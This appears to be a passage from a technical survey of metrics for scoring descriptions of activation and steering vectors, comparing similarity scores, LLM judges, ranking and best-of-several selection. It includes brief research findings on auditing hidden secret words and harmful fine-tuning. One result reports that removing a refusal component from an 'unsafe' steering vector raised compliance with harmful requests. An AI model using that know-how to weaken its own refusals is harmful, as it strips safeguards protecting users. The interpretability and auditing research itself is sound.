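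The negative BERTScores imply that the paper uses rescaled values. A negative score means that an answer was less similar to its reference than two random sentences are to each other. *SelfIE* scored −0.343 on fact questions. With a baseline of 0.83, this corresponds to a raw score of 0.77, which would look good to someone unfamiliar with the scale. The new reader's lead of 0.110 over the activation oracle would shrink to about 0.02 on the raw scale.

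Part of *SelfIE*'s deficit may come from the form of its answers. Many reference answers to fact questions are only a word or two long, such as "France". *SelfIE* scored 0.019 on ROUGE-L for these questions, about the same as a 100-word text that contains a correct one-word answer would score. The score alone cannot be used to distinguish a reader that missed the fact from one that included it in a long text. Trained readers have an advantage here because they learned the expected format.

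The lead over LatentQA is small but probably real. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares the two readers question by question and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.028 for the difference in ROUGE-L, but the new reader scored higher on only 54% of the questions. Individual scores vary widely because short answers tend to match completely or not at all. On fact questions, ROUGE-L has an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

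A false answer can earn credit under ROUGE-L. In one case, the source text was about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon and redeploying them. The reader's answer was that Lebanese security forces were moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees, which gets the actor, the action and the event wrong. The answer still shares "security", "forces", "in" and "to" with the reference in that order, so its ROUGE-L is 0.18 by the formula above. That is close to the reader's average of 0.204 on gist questions.

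### Cosine between sentence embeddings

With E(x) as the embedding of a whole text x, the similarity score is:

cos(E(d), E(y)) = E(d) · E(y) / (‖E(d)‖ · ‖E(y)‖)

Feldhus and Kopf describe this as the typical way to measure semantic similarity when the right concept is known, and note that several studies use it as a sanity check. It works for texts of any length and can score "foliage" as close to "leaf". If a model gives "green foliage of a tree" a cosine of 0.80 with its label, whether that score is good depends on several things besides meaning.

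Unrelated texts can have a high cosine because their embeddings share a common part. In a simplified model, every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a part m, which is the same for all texts, and a part u(x) at right angles to m, which depends on the text. Then

cos(E(d), E(y)) = ‖m‖² + u(d) · u(y)

Two unrelated texts have u(d) · u(y) = 0 but still score ‖m‖². If ‖m‖² is 0.64, scores range only from 0.64 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

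The size of the common part depends on the embedding model, so a score of 0.80 can mean different things for different models. The BERTScore baseline of 0.83 shows how large the effect can be, since 0.80 on that scale would be below the average for random sentences. That baseline applies to token matching with one RoBERTa model, so anyone who uses sentence embeddings has to measure the baseline for their own model, for example by averaging the cosine similarity over many descriptions paired with the wrong labels.

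A long description usually covers more than the target, and the extra content moves its embedding away from the label's. If a text covers k unrelated topics equally, and its embedding is the sum of k orthogonal vectors of equal length, one per topic, then its cosine similarity with any one topic is 1/√k. A description that names the target and three other things would score 0.5, even if all four were correct. Real embeddings don't follow this formula exactly, but extra topics still lower the score. This is a problem for descriptions of ordinary activation vectors, which represent many things at once.

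Stock phrases affect the cosine like an extra topic. The autoencoder descriptions that Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined typically open with the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone". For a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, finance came up only in passing after such an opening. These openings lower the cosine for every description if the target labels lack them, and raise it, even for wrong pairs, if the labels share them.

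Opposite concepts often have a high cosine similarity because embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts. This is a serious weakness for steering vectors, because reversing the sign of a vector that points from sadness to happiness gives a vector for sadness. A description of the opposite concept could therefore score nearly as well as a correct one. Readers can preserve the sign. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues built vectors by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. One safeguard is to compute the cosine with the opposite concept as well and report the difference.

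There are two common corrections for the shared part. Baseline rescaling works as it does for BERTScore, with b equal to the average cosine of unrelated pairs. Centring subtracts the average embedding μ of a collection of texts before taking the cosine:

centred similarity = cos(E(d) − μ, E(y) − μ)

In the simplified model, μ equals m and the two corrections give the same result, (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44 for the leaf example. On real data they differ, because rescaling applies the same formula to every pair and so keeps their ranking, while centring changes the vectors themselves and can reorder the pairs. Centring can also remove the effect of stock phrases if the researcher subtracts one average for the descriptions and another for the labels, since each group has its own style.

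Centring has a drawback when the concepts are similar. If all the labels in a test name animals, the average embedding represents "animal", and subtracting it removes the credit that a description of a cat would get for the target "dog". That may be what the researcher wants, but the score then depends on the other concepts in the test. Neither correction helps with opposites. A reader can also have a high average cosine and still rarely place the right concept first, as a later section explains.

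#### Where the method came from

Comparing neuron labels by embedding similarity became common in research on vision models. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and texts in the same space. The method computes the CLIP similarity between every image in a set and every word in a list of candidates, and records how strongly a neuron responds to each image. It then labels the neuron with the word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's responses.

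Oikarinen and Weng tried several measures of this match. One is the cosine between the two lists of numbers. Another, weighted pointwise mutual information, takes the set B of images that activate the neuron most and scores a word t by

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where p(t | B) is how well the word fits those images, p(t) is how well it fits images in general, and λ is a weight. The second term penalises words that suit almost any image, so it has a purpose similar to that of a baseline. A soft version, which lets each image belong to B to a degree, worked best. To check the results, they used neurons in the output layer, where the right label is the name of a class, and computed the cosine between the text embeddings of the chosen word and the class name. This check is the direct ancestor of the cosine score for descriptions.

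For language models, free-text descriptions have largely replaced fixed word lists. Feldhus and Kopf recount that the influential step was having GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron from the texts that activate it. Researchers have shifted towards testing whether a description predicts a feature's behaviour, and they still use cosine similarity mainly where they know the target. One extension compares several descriptions of the same feature. Low similarity among them suggests that the feature has more than one meaning.

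### A judge's rating

A judge can grade how well a description fits its target according to written instructions, called a rubric. It can accept "foliage" for "leaf" and reject "not the leaf of a tree", which none of the other scores does reliably. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Claude Sonnet grades the oracle's guess at a secret word on a scale with four levels:

| Grade | Meaning |
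|---|---|
| 3 | The target word or an inflected form of it |
| 2 | A close neighbour in meaning, or a valid clue for the guessing game |
| 1 | Only the broad category |
| 0 | An unrelated word, a refusal or an invention |

A grade of at least 2 counts as semantic recovery. The paper gives "tree" for "leaf" and "banner" for "flag" as examples of answers that deserve credit but get none from word match. It defines exact recovery in two ways, by a grade of 3 and by the letter rule. These definitions differ for a word like "leaves", which is an inflected form of "leaf" but fails the letter rule.

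The threshold has a large effect on the results. The paper compares oracles trained on different models: the original model, a model with a different secret word from the one in the test, and a model with the same secret word. For one type of word-guessing model, the recovery rates were:

| Oracle trained on | Exact | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
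| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracles rank in the same order under both measures, and the paper's surprising result also holds under both: training on a model with the same secret made the oracle worse at naming that secret. But lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds 5 points for the best oracle and 16 for the worst, which narrows the gap between them from 59 points to 48.

A rubric for single words may not suit longer descriptions. This one tells the judge to grade the word in quotation marks or, if there are none, the last content word. "Green foliage of a tree" and "the bark of a tree" would therefore both get a 2, because the judge would grade only the word "tree". A rubric for phrases should tell the judge to assess the whole text and how to treat descriptions that are too broad, too narrow or correct apart from one false detail.

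*Universal Activation Verbalizer* handles the last case by asking for two grades from 0 to 5, one for the topic and one for the factual details. The judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, read the source text instead of the reference answer, so the wording of the reference does not affect them. (A steering vector has no source text, and its judge has to work from the label.) A grade of 3 or more means that the source at least partly supports the answer. Each judge graded 50 answers per task:

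| Task | Judge | Average topic grade | Topic at least 3 | Details at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.60 | 70% | 24% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.36 | 64% | 30% |
| Comprehension | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.06 | 54% | 24% |
| Comprehension | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.56 | 40% | 26% |
| Gist | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.34 | 16% | 6% |
| Gist | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.42 | 8% | 4% |

Grading topic and detail separately is useful because answers to fact questions passed on topic more than twice as often as on details, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore combine the two. ROUGE-L was also higher for comprehension questions (0.297) than for fact questions (0.233), although both judges gave answers to fact questions better topic grades.

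The two judges graded differently enough to affect the results. One rated 54% of the comprehension answers on topic and the other 40%, so they disagreed on at least 7 of the 50 answers. On gist questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave a higher average topic grade than the other judge but passed half as many answers. Papers that report only the average or only the pass rate could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which judge is stricter. Reporting the full distribution of grades avoids this problem.

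Judges can also be distracted by stock phrases. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave autoencoder descriptions to a language model and asked it to work out how a model had been fine-tuned. The language model treated the recurring openings about genre and format as the main signal, and its final answer rarely mentioned the harmful behaviour. Grades also varied across five repetitions of each audit, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest exceeds the half-point gap between the average grades of activation oracles and autoencoders in the same comparison.

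Two language-model judges can agree and both be wrong, because they can share the same errors. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used no human raters, and Feldhus and Kopf find that human evaluation is less common in this field than in neighbouring ones. They attribute this partly to the cost and difficulty of deciding what a component with several meanings does. People can check a judge more easily when the target is known, because they only have to compare two short texts.

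A researcher can have people grade a random sample of the same pairs, without seeing the judge's grades, and then compute Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the person and the judge agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The formula has the same form as baseline rescaling and corrects a similar problem. If the person and the judge each accept 90% of the descriptions, they will agree on 82% by chance. An agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.33. The sample should include many borderline descriptions, such as "tree" for "leaf", because the threshold matters most for those.

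## Ranking the target among candidate concepts

Ranking removes the need to know an embedding model's baseline, because the baseline affects every candidate equally. The result still depends on how the researcher treats ties, what orders the candidates, and how many descriptions the reader may write for each vector.

### Ties

The definition of rank given earlier counts only the distractors that score strictly higher than the target. Let g be their number, and let t be the number of distractors with exactly the same score as the target. A researcher can then choose between three rules:

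lenient: r = 1 + g

average: r = 1 + g + t/2

strict: r = 1 + g + t

A perfect description of the SAE feature that shares its label with 50 others gets rank 1, 26 or 51, depending on how ties are counted. *PinCLIP* (2026), a paper about image and text search at Pinterest, uses the strict rule, counting a search as successful at K only if fewer than K distractors score at least as high as the right answer.

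Embedding similarities rarely tie unless two labels are identical, but a judge's grades tie all the time. Suppose a judge grades ten candidates from 0 to 3 against the description "something" and gives every one of them a 1. Under the lenient rule the target has rank 1, so a reader that wrote "something" for every vector would reach a recall@1 of 100%. If the researcher breaks ties at random, the target is equally likely to land on any position from g + 1 to g + t + 1, and its chance of being in the top k is

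(k − g) / (t + 1), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

For "something" this chance is 1/10 at k = 1, the same as guessing. Averaging over random orders is the fairest way to handle ties when computing recall. The lenient and strict results can also be computed without extra model calls, and a large gap between them means that the score depends heavily on how ties are broken.

### Summarising the ranks

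With ranks r₁, …, rₙ for n vectors, the usual summaries are recall@k, the median rank, the mean rank, and

mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = (1/n) · Σ 1/rᵢ

The table computes them for five ranks in a pool of 1,000 and for two variations, each of which improves a single rank.

| Statistic | 1, 1, 3, 12, 400 | 1, 1, 3, 12, 40 | 1, 1, 1, 12, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Recall@10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
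| Recall@100 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| MRR | 0.484 | 0.488 | 0.617 |
| Median rank | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 83.4 | 11.4 | 83.0 |

The mean rank depends almost entirely on the worst-ranked target. With five targets, moving one from rank 400 to 40 lowers the mean by 72, while moving another from 3 to 1 hardly changes it. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), by contrast, mostly reflects the top few positions. The median is unaffected by how bad the ranks in the worse half are.

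MRR adds limited information to recall@1, because it always lies between recall@1 and (1 + recall@1)/2. A target in first place contributes 1 to the sum, and any other target contributes at most 1/2. For the first list, the range is 0.40 to 0.70. Recall at a larger k gives more information about the failures, because it separates near misses from descriptions unrelated to the target.

### Searching with embeddings

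The least compute-intensive way to rank a large pool of candidates is to treat the description as a search query. Pepper and colleagues embed the document for each Wikipedia topic once, using GTE-large, a standard embedding model. They then embed each description and sort the topics by similarity to it.

The search index contains all 49,637 topics, not just those in the test, so each target has 49,636 distractors. On the project's web page, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) report using 44,673 topics for training and 4,964 for testing, which means the adapter trained on about nine in ten of the distractors. This probably makes the test harder, since an adapter that had memorised its training topics would tend to name one of them instead of the target.

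The main test used a larger adapter than the scalar one described earlier. It computes f(h) = Wh + b, where W is a full matrix, and has 16.8 million parameters. With one description per topic, it reached a recall@1 of 82.9%, compared with 0.04% (about two of the 4,964 test topics) for untrained *SelfIE*. Recall@100 was 98.4% for the adapter and 0.9% for untrained *SelfIE*, while a random order would give 0.2%. The median rank was therefore 1 with the trained adapter and above 100 without it.

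One test topic shows where the difference comes from. The untrained reader described "a small bay or inlet of the sea", which fits many places in an encyclopedia. The trained adapter wrote "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". The name is enough to find the right document among 49,637, although the claim about the battle is false. In a large index, a specific name improves the retrieval score, and a wrong detail after it lowers the score only slightly.

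Recall@1 can also exaggerate the difference between two readers that both come close. On Gemma 2 9B, Pepper and colleagues found a recall@1 of 81.3% for the full-matrix adapter and 46.9% for the scalar one, a gap of 34 points. At k = 100 the gap was only 5 points, 98.5% against 93.3%. In 87% of the cases where the scalar adapter failed to put the right topic first, it still put it in the top 100. (These figures come from the best of six descriptions, a procedure explained below.)

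An adapter trained on SAE labels does much worse at this task. On Llama-3.1-8B, one such adapter had a recall@1 of 0.8%, slightly below the 1.3% of untrained *SelfIE* under the same procedure. Yet the adapter clearly beat *SelfIE* at describing SAE features. SAE labels often name broad categories of text, so an adapter that learns their style probably doesn't learn to name one topic out of 50,000.

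A judge interprets descriptions better than an embedding does, but it is impractical to run on 50,000 documents for every vector. A researcher can combine the two by using the embedding to select the top 100 documents and the judge to rerank them. The search's recall@100 then limits how often the target can rank first. With the trained adapter's descriptions, even a perfect judge could rank at most 98.4% of the topics first.

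### Letting a judge pick from a list

When the pool is small, a judge can read all the candidates at once and choose one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used this method to compare four readers of steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B:

- The MAEM (maximally-activating example metamodel) is their own reader, which writes example texts.
- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes descriptions of up to 200 tokens.
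- The J-lens turns a vector into a ranked list of tokens. A language model rewrites the top ten as a short summary for the judge.
- Corpus search returns the eight passages, out of 10 million tokens of web text, whose activations align best with the vector.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received up to eight texts from one reader and ten numbered candidates, and returned the number of the candidate it chose. For the AxBench vectors, the distractors were nine concepts from the same genre as the target. For the persona vectors, the candidates were five behaviours and their opposites. The last row of the table shows how often the judge chose correctly when given new texts written about the concept.

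| Reader | Prose (334) | Code (128) | Mathematics (38) | All AxBench (500) | Personas (119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 69.5% | 42.1% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 48.4% | 23.7% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 21.1% | 31.6% | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| New texts about the concept | 99.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% | 91.4% | 99.2% |

The MAEM and the autoencoder score too closely to rank one above the other. The MAEM leads by 3 points on the prose vectors (p = 0.06), and the autoencoder leads by 2 points on the persona vectors. Both clearly outperform the J-lens and corpus search on each set.

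The MAEM's headline accuracy of 95.8% covers only prose concepts. It falls to 85.0% when code and mathematics are included. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because the judge recognised only half of the mathematical concepts even from texts written to express them. The autoencoder reached that limit, scoring 50.0% on mathematics, but with only 38 concepts its lead over the MAEM there is just three vectors.

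The number of texts matters much more for weak readers than for strong ones. On prose, going from one text to eight raised the MAEM's score from 93.7% to 95.8%, and corpus search's from 42.8% to 61.4%. A single web passage may match the vector for an incidental reason, and seeing several makes the common theme easier for a judge to spot. Comparisons should also mention length, since the MAEM's texts averaged 49 tokens and the autoencoder's 194.

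The judge's mistakes suggest that it relies more on content than on form. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 texts from the MAEM were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge chose by topic. For imperative phrases and calls to action, the J-lens returned adjectives such as "captivating" and "thrilling", and the judge chose "instances of the word 'show'". The persona pool also reveals sign errors because it contains opposites. For a vector representing the wish to remove safety precautions, the J-lens returned "freedom" and "restrictions", and the judge chose the behaviour of endorsing oversight.

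If the judge picks a single candidate, the researcher can compute only recall@1. To compute MRR or recall@3, the researcher has to ask the judge to rank the whole list or grade every candidate separately, though separate grades can again produce ties.

#### The order of the candidates

Language models often favour certain positions in a list, which can distort the result. Suppose a judge recognises 60% of the concepts and picks the first of ten candidates whenever it is unsure. Its accuracy is 100% if the target always comes first, 60% if it never does, and 64% if its position is random. Shuffling the list for every vector removes the systematic error. Another option is to show the list in ten rotations, so that the target appears once in every position, and average the results. This takes ten times as many judge calls, but the spread across rotations also measures how strongly the judge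 favours certain positions.

In a separate test of text coherence, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of passages in both orders. They counted a win only if the judge preferred the same passage both times, and treated disagreements as ties. The same rule works for a pool of two concepts, but a list of ten has more than three million possible orders, too many to test them all.

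#### Refusals

A judge can also fail to answer. In a trial run with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, a content filter blocked 66% of the MAEM's sets of eight texts and 29% of the autoencoder's. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, which blocked none.

If the original judge had been kept and every refusal counted as an error, the MAEM could not have scored above 34%, nor the autoencoder above 71%. The comparison would mostly have measured how often each reader's texts triggered the filter. Excluding refusals could also skew the comparison, because each reader would be scored on a different set of concepts, and the blocked concepts may be easier or harder than the rest. If a researcher cannot change the judge, the best remaining option is to compare the readers only on concepts where the judge answered for all of them, and to report each reader's refusal rate.

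### Letting the reader score the candidates

The reader itself can also order the candidates, without writing a description. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested this on the taboo task, in which a model hides a secret word. They gave an activation oracle the vectors and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?", and then computed how likely the oracle was to answer with each of 20 words. If c consists of the tokens c₁, …, cₘ, its score is

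s(c) = Σ over j = 1, …, m of log p(cⱼ | vectors, question, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁)

and its share of the probability among all candidates is

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ over c′ in C of exp(s(c′))

The oracle's choice is the word with the highest share. For comparison, each oracle also answered in free text, and an answer counted as correct if the secret word appeared in it before any of the other 19 words. Each of the four oracles received 6,000 samples, one for each combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the model with the secret, and three questions to the oracle.

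| Oracle | Free text | Forced choice | Wrong free-text answers naming no candidate that forced choice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 32% |

Every oracle was more accurate in forced choice than in free text, and two more than doubled their accuracy. The ranking of the oracles also depended on the answer format. Gemma-3-27B was first in free text but third in forced choice, while Gemma-2-9B moved from last to second.

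Torrielli and colleagues explain the gain by surface form competition, an idea that Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021 for ordinary language models. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so every plausible wording takes probability away from the right one. Suppose the target is "leaf", and an oracle gives a probability of 0.30 to "secret", which is not among the 20 candidates. The candidates share 0.20, with 0.12 for "leaf", 0.03 for "moon" and 0.05 for the other 18 combined. In free text the oracle wrongly answers "secret", but among the candidates "leaf" ranks first with 0.12/0.20 = 60%.

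The wrong answers support this explanation. Between 98% and 100% of them named none of the 20 words, so the oracles rarely chose a wrong candidate. Instead they wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question, or wrote nothing.

Forced choice also introduces errors. On Gemma-3-27B, correcting 32% of the wrong answers should have raised the accuracy from 43.3% to about 61%. It rose to only 55.0%, so forced choice must have failed where free text had succeeded on about 6% of all samples. One possible cause is that the oracle assigns some candidates higher probabilities than others regardless of what the vectors contain. The subtraction that Chen and colleagues use for *SelfIE* would reduce this bias by scoring each candidate as its log probability with the vectors minus its log probability without them.

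Because s(c) is a sum of negative numbers, each additional token lowers it. A one-token concept with a log probability of −3 ranks above a four-token phrase that averages −1 per token and totals −4. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, since the phrase then scores −1 and the one-token concept still scores −3. Whether to divide hardly matters for single common nouns, but it could decide the ranking for a pool of labels like those in AxBench, which range from a word to a long phrase.

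The share p(c) also measures confidence. For each oracle, the more confident half of the forced choices was correct at least 90% of the time. When Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to state their confidence as a number, the answers were nearly always high and gave no useful signal.

A high score in forced choice shows that the reader can recognise the concept, but the reader may still not mention it in a description. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates to offer, and so has to rely on the descriptions. For Gemma-2-9B's oracle, the relevant accuracy is then 21.7%, not the 59.0% it reaches in forced choice.

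### Keeping the best of several descriptions

A reader can write several descriptions of the same vector, and the researcher then has to decide which one to rank. The abstract of the paper by Pepper and colleagues gives a recall@1 of 94% for the trained adapter, not 82.9%, because it counts the best rank among six descriptions. With ranks r₁, …, r₆ for one topic, the score uses

r = min(r₁, …, r₆)

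The six descriptions differ in the injection scale, the factor that sets the length of the inserted vector. *Self-explaining SAE features*, a post from 2024, reports that a low scale often leads to contradictory explanations and a high one to generic phrases that fit almost any word. Pepper and colleagues test a grid of 12 scales between 0.1 and 23.3 on a small calibration subset to find the six neighbouring scales that work best for each combination of reader and dataset. They generate one description at each of these six scales for every test topic.

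| Reader and statistic | One description at scale 1.0 | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adapter, recall@1 | 82.9% | 93.7% |
| Trained adapter, recall@100 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Untrained *SelfIE*, recall@1 | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| Untrained *SelfIE*, recall@100 | 0.9% | 17.2% |

This procedure combines the effects of tuning and selection. Tuning replaces the scale of 1.0 with scales that suit the reader better, and anyone could use the tuned scales on a new vector. Selection picks the description with the best rank out of the six for each topic, which requires knowing the target and so can't be done for an unknown vector.

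Tuning must account for part of the untrained reader's gain. If each of the six scales succeeded on only 0.9% of the topics, as scale 1.0 did, together they would succeed on at most 5.4%, even if no two succeeded on the same topic. The untrained reader reached 17.2%, so at least one scale must have a recall@100 of 17.2/6 ≈ 2.9% or more on its own. Tuning a single scale therefore raises recall@100 from 0.9% to between 2.9% and 17.2%, and selection accounts for the rest.

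Most of the trained adapter's gain probably comes from selection, because Pepper and colleagues say the adapter needs no further scale tuning for this task. Measuring recall at a single scale, chosen on the calibration topics and then used for every test topic, would separate the effects of tuning and selection for both readers. The difference between that recall and the result at scale 1.0 would be the effect of tuning, and its difference from the best-of-six result would be the effect of selection.

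Scoring only the best of several descriptions inflates results most when there are few candidates. If a reader's descriptions contain no information about the target, each has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking it first among ten candidates. The probability that at least one of six independent descriptions does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With 49,637 candidate topics, that probability is only 0.01%.

#### How much it helps to know the target

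The secret-word experiment directly measures this advantage. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 free-text answers for each question. One way to combine them is to take the most frequent answer, which requires no knowledge of the secret. Another is to count a success if any of the 20 names the secret word.

| Oracle | Single answer | Most frequent of 20 | Any of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 40.2% | 56% |
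| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 21.9% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 42.9% | 54% |

Taking the most frequent of several answers did not improve on taking a single answer. Counting a success if any of the answers was correct added between 11 and 22 points, but that gain wouldn't help an auditor who doesn't know the target word. Sampling several answers is still useful because the share that agree predicts correctness better than the oracle's stated confidence.

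A method that rarely names the target concept can still score well if it gets enough attempts. Pepper and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, where the model has to identify Plato without naming him. They generated 10 descriptions at each of 32 layers and about 20 token positions, for a total of about 6,400 per question. Untrained *SelfIE* named the intermediate concept at least once in 56.4% of 500 questions, and the trained adapter did so in 91.0%. Among the questions where both succeeded, only 0.38% of the untrained descriptions and 4.26% of the trained ones contained the name. These lower percentages are a much better guide to what a person would find by reading a few descriptions.

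Choosing the layer raises the same issue. On 92 questions of this type, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that the J-lens named the missing link in 20.7% of cases at layer 42, which the other readers also used. Combining eight layers fixed in advance raised this to 41.3%. The original J-lens paper takes the target's best rank over all layers, and that rule gave 62.0% on these questions. On 102 short passages with an unstated theme, however, the best-rank rule gave 9.8%, no better than the 10.8% at layer 42.

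Picking one layer for a whole test distorts the results less than picking one for each vector, but it can still change a conclusion. When Pepper and colleagues averaged over the middle half of the layers in four Qwen-2.5 models, recall@1 rose steadily with model size. At each model's best layer, however, recall@1 was lower for the 32B model (32.3%) than for the 14B model (39.9%).

#### Noisy scores

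When a score involves chance, like the hit rate that Pepper and colleagues measure by generation scoring, selecting the best-scoring label causes a further error. If six identical copies of a label with a true hit rate of 50% are each tested on ten new texts, the best of the six will score about 70% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the label's hit rate by about 20 percentage points.

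They avoid this by scoring the chosen description a second time, with a new random seed, and reporting only the second result. In the example, this brings the expected score back to 50%. If the six descriptions really differ in quality, the benefit of choosing a better one remains.

Rescoring changes nothing for embedding retrieval, because the same description always gets the same rank in the same index. Pepper and colleagues therefore report the best rank directly. This is correct as far as noise is concerned, but picking the best rank still relies on knowing the target. Generation scoring avoids this problem because it needs no reference label. A researcher can use it to choose among six descriptions of an unknown feature, and can test the method on known concepts by choosing the same way and ranking only the chosen description. For vectors without a firing threshold, the researcher can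 choose the description most similar to the other five, or use a scale fixed in advance.

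## Scoring descriptions of steering effects

A description of a steering vector can match either the concept researchers used to build the vector or the change in the model's answers when they add it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored readers against the original concept, which takes no further experiment. To score a description against the observed effect, researchers first have to steer the model and look at what it writes.

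### When the effect differs from the name

A steering vector often changes more behaviours than the one it is named for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours and had a judge grade the steered answers from 1 to 4 on all 67. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for "initiative" significantly changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

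A single pattern, elaborate answers versus terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Initiative is on the elaborate side, as are deeper explanations. "More elaborate answers" may therefore describe the initiative vector's effect better than its label does, but a reader that gave this description would earn little credit if the target is "initiative".

A steering vector's effect can also be narrower than its name. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors from unsafe and safe answers. At layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, the "unsafe" vector mainly represented cyberattacks. The unsafe vectors also contained a refusal component, and in three of four combinations of model and layer, adding the vector did not make the model comply with more harmful requests. Removing a refusal component from the layer-13 vector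 raised its score on a compliance benchmark from 0.057 to 0.352, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sometimes steering with a vector for one concept produces the effect of another. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. With the "surprise" vector, an emotion classifier gave the model's speech an average probability of 0.136 for surprise and 0.463 for happiness. With the "angry" vector, the averages were 0.177 for anger and 0.328 for happiness. Four random directions of the same length gave happiness probabilities between 0.159 and 0.237, close to the 0.181 without steering. The model does represent the difference between these emotions, since a simple classifier trained on its layer 8 activations distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech 66% of the time, twice the chance rate. "Happy speech"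 therefore describes the surprise vector's effect fairly well, even though it is wrong about the vector's origin.

Two vectors for the same concept can have different effects. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), two methods each produced a vector for one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One vector reduced a second kind of hallucination and the other increased it, so no single label describes both effects.

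A paper should state whether it scores a description d against the concept of origin c or against a text e about the observed effect, because s(d, c) and s(d, e) are separate scores.

### Describing the difference between steered and unsteered answers

Hiramatsu and colleagues needed names for vectors that had no concept of origin. They had trained a small SAE with 16 features on differences between individual activations, to split a steering vector into parts, and only steering could show what each part did. Their procedure has four steps:

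1. Generate answers to 10 general instructions, with and without the vector.
2. Show both sets of answers to a language model (GPT-5.4), which writes a short description of what the vector adds.
3. Generate steered answers to 128 other instructions.
4. Have a judge (GPT-5.4-nano) grade from 0 to 2 how well each new answer fits the description.

The alignment score is the average of the 128 grades. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only vectors that scored above 1.0 and whose descriptions were relevant to the data behind the original vector. The new instructions in step 3 matter because a description based on ten answers may reflect the subjects of those instructions.

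A researcher can use the same procedure to score a reader. One way is to take the description from step 2 as the reference label e and compare the reader's description with it, using any of the similarity or ranking methods above. Another is to put the reader's description through steps 3 and 4. This second method avoids penalising a correct description for its wording, because the description doesn't have to match another model's phrasing.

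Two vectors with very different effects can both get an alignment score of 1.1. One might produce the described concept fully in 55% of answers and not at all in the others, while the other produces it weakly in nearly every answer. The judge also grades only steered answers, so a description such as "gives helpful information" would score well for almost any vector, because it fits the unsteered answers too. Grading the unsteered answers to the same instructions and subtracting their average score would remove this advantage.

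The grading scheme comes from Wu and colleagues, who separately grade the concept, the fluency of the text and whether it follows the instruction. When they asked for one overall grade, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. That suits a test of whether steering is useful, but only the concept grade should count when testing a description, because an answer that ignores its instruction can still show the effect described.

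Human ratings provide some support for these judges. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that five people each rated 30 steered texts from Gemma-2-9B, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That check used concepts fixed in advance. Hiramatsu and colleagues used language models both to write the descriptions and to grade them, with no human labels for comparison.

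#### Telling effects apart

A description can only identify a vector by its effect if other vectors have different effects. To test this, Hiramatsu and colleagues embedded the answers to 128 further instructions and computed the shift that each vector v causes on instruction i:

δᵢ(v) = E(answer i with v) − E(answer i without v)

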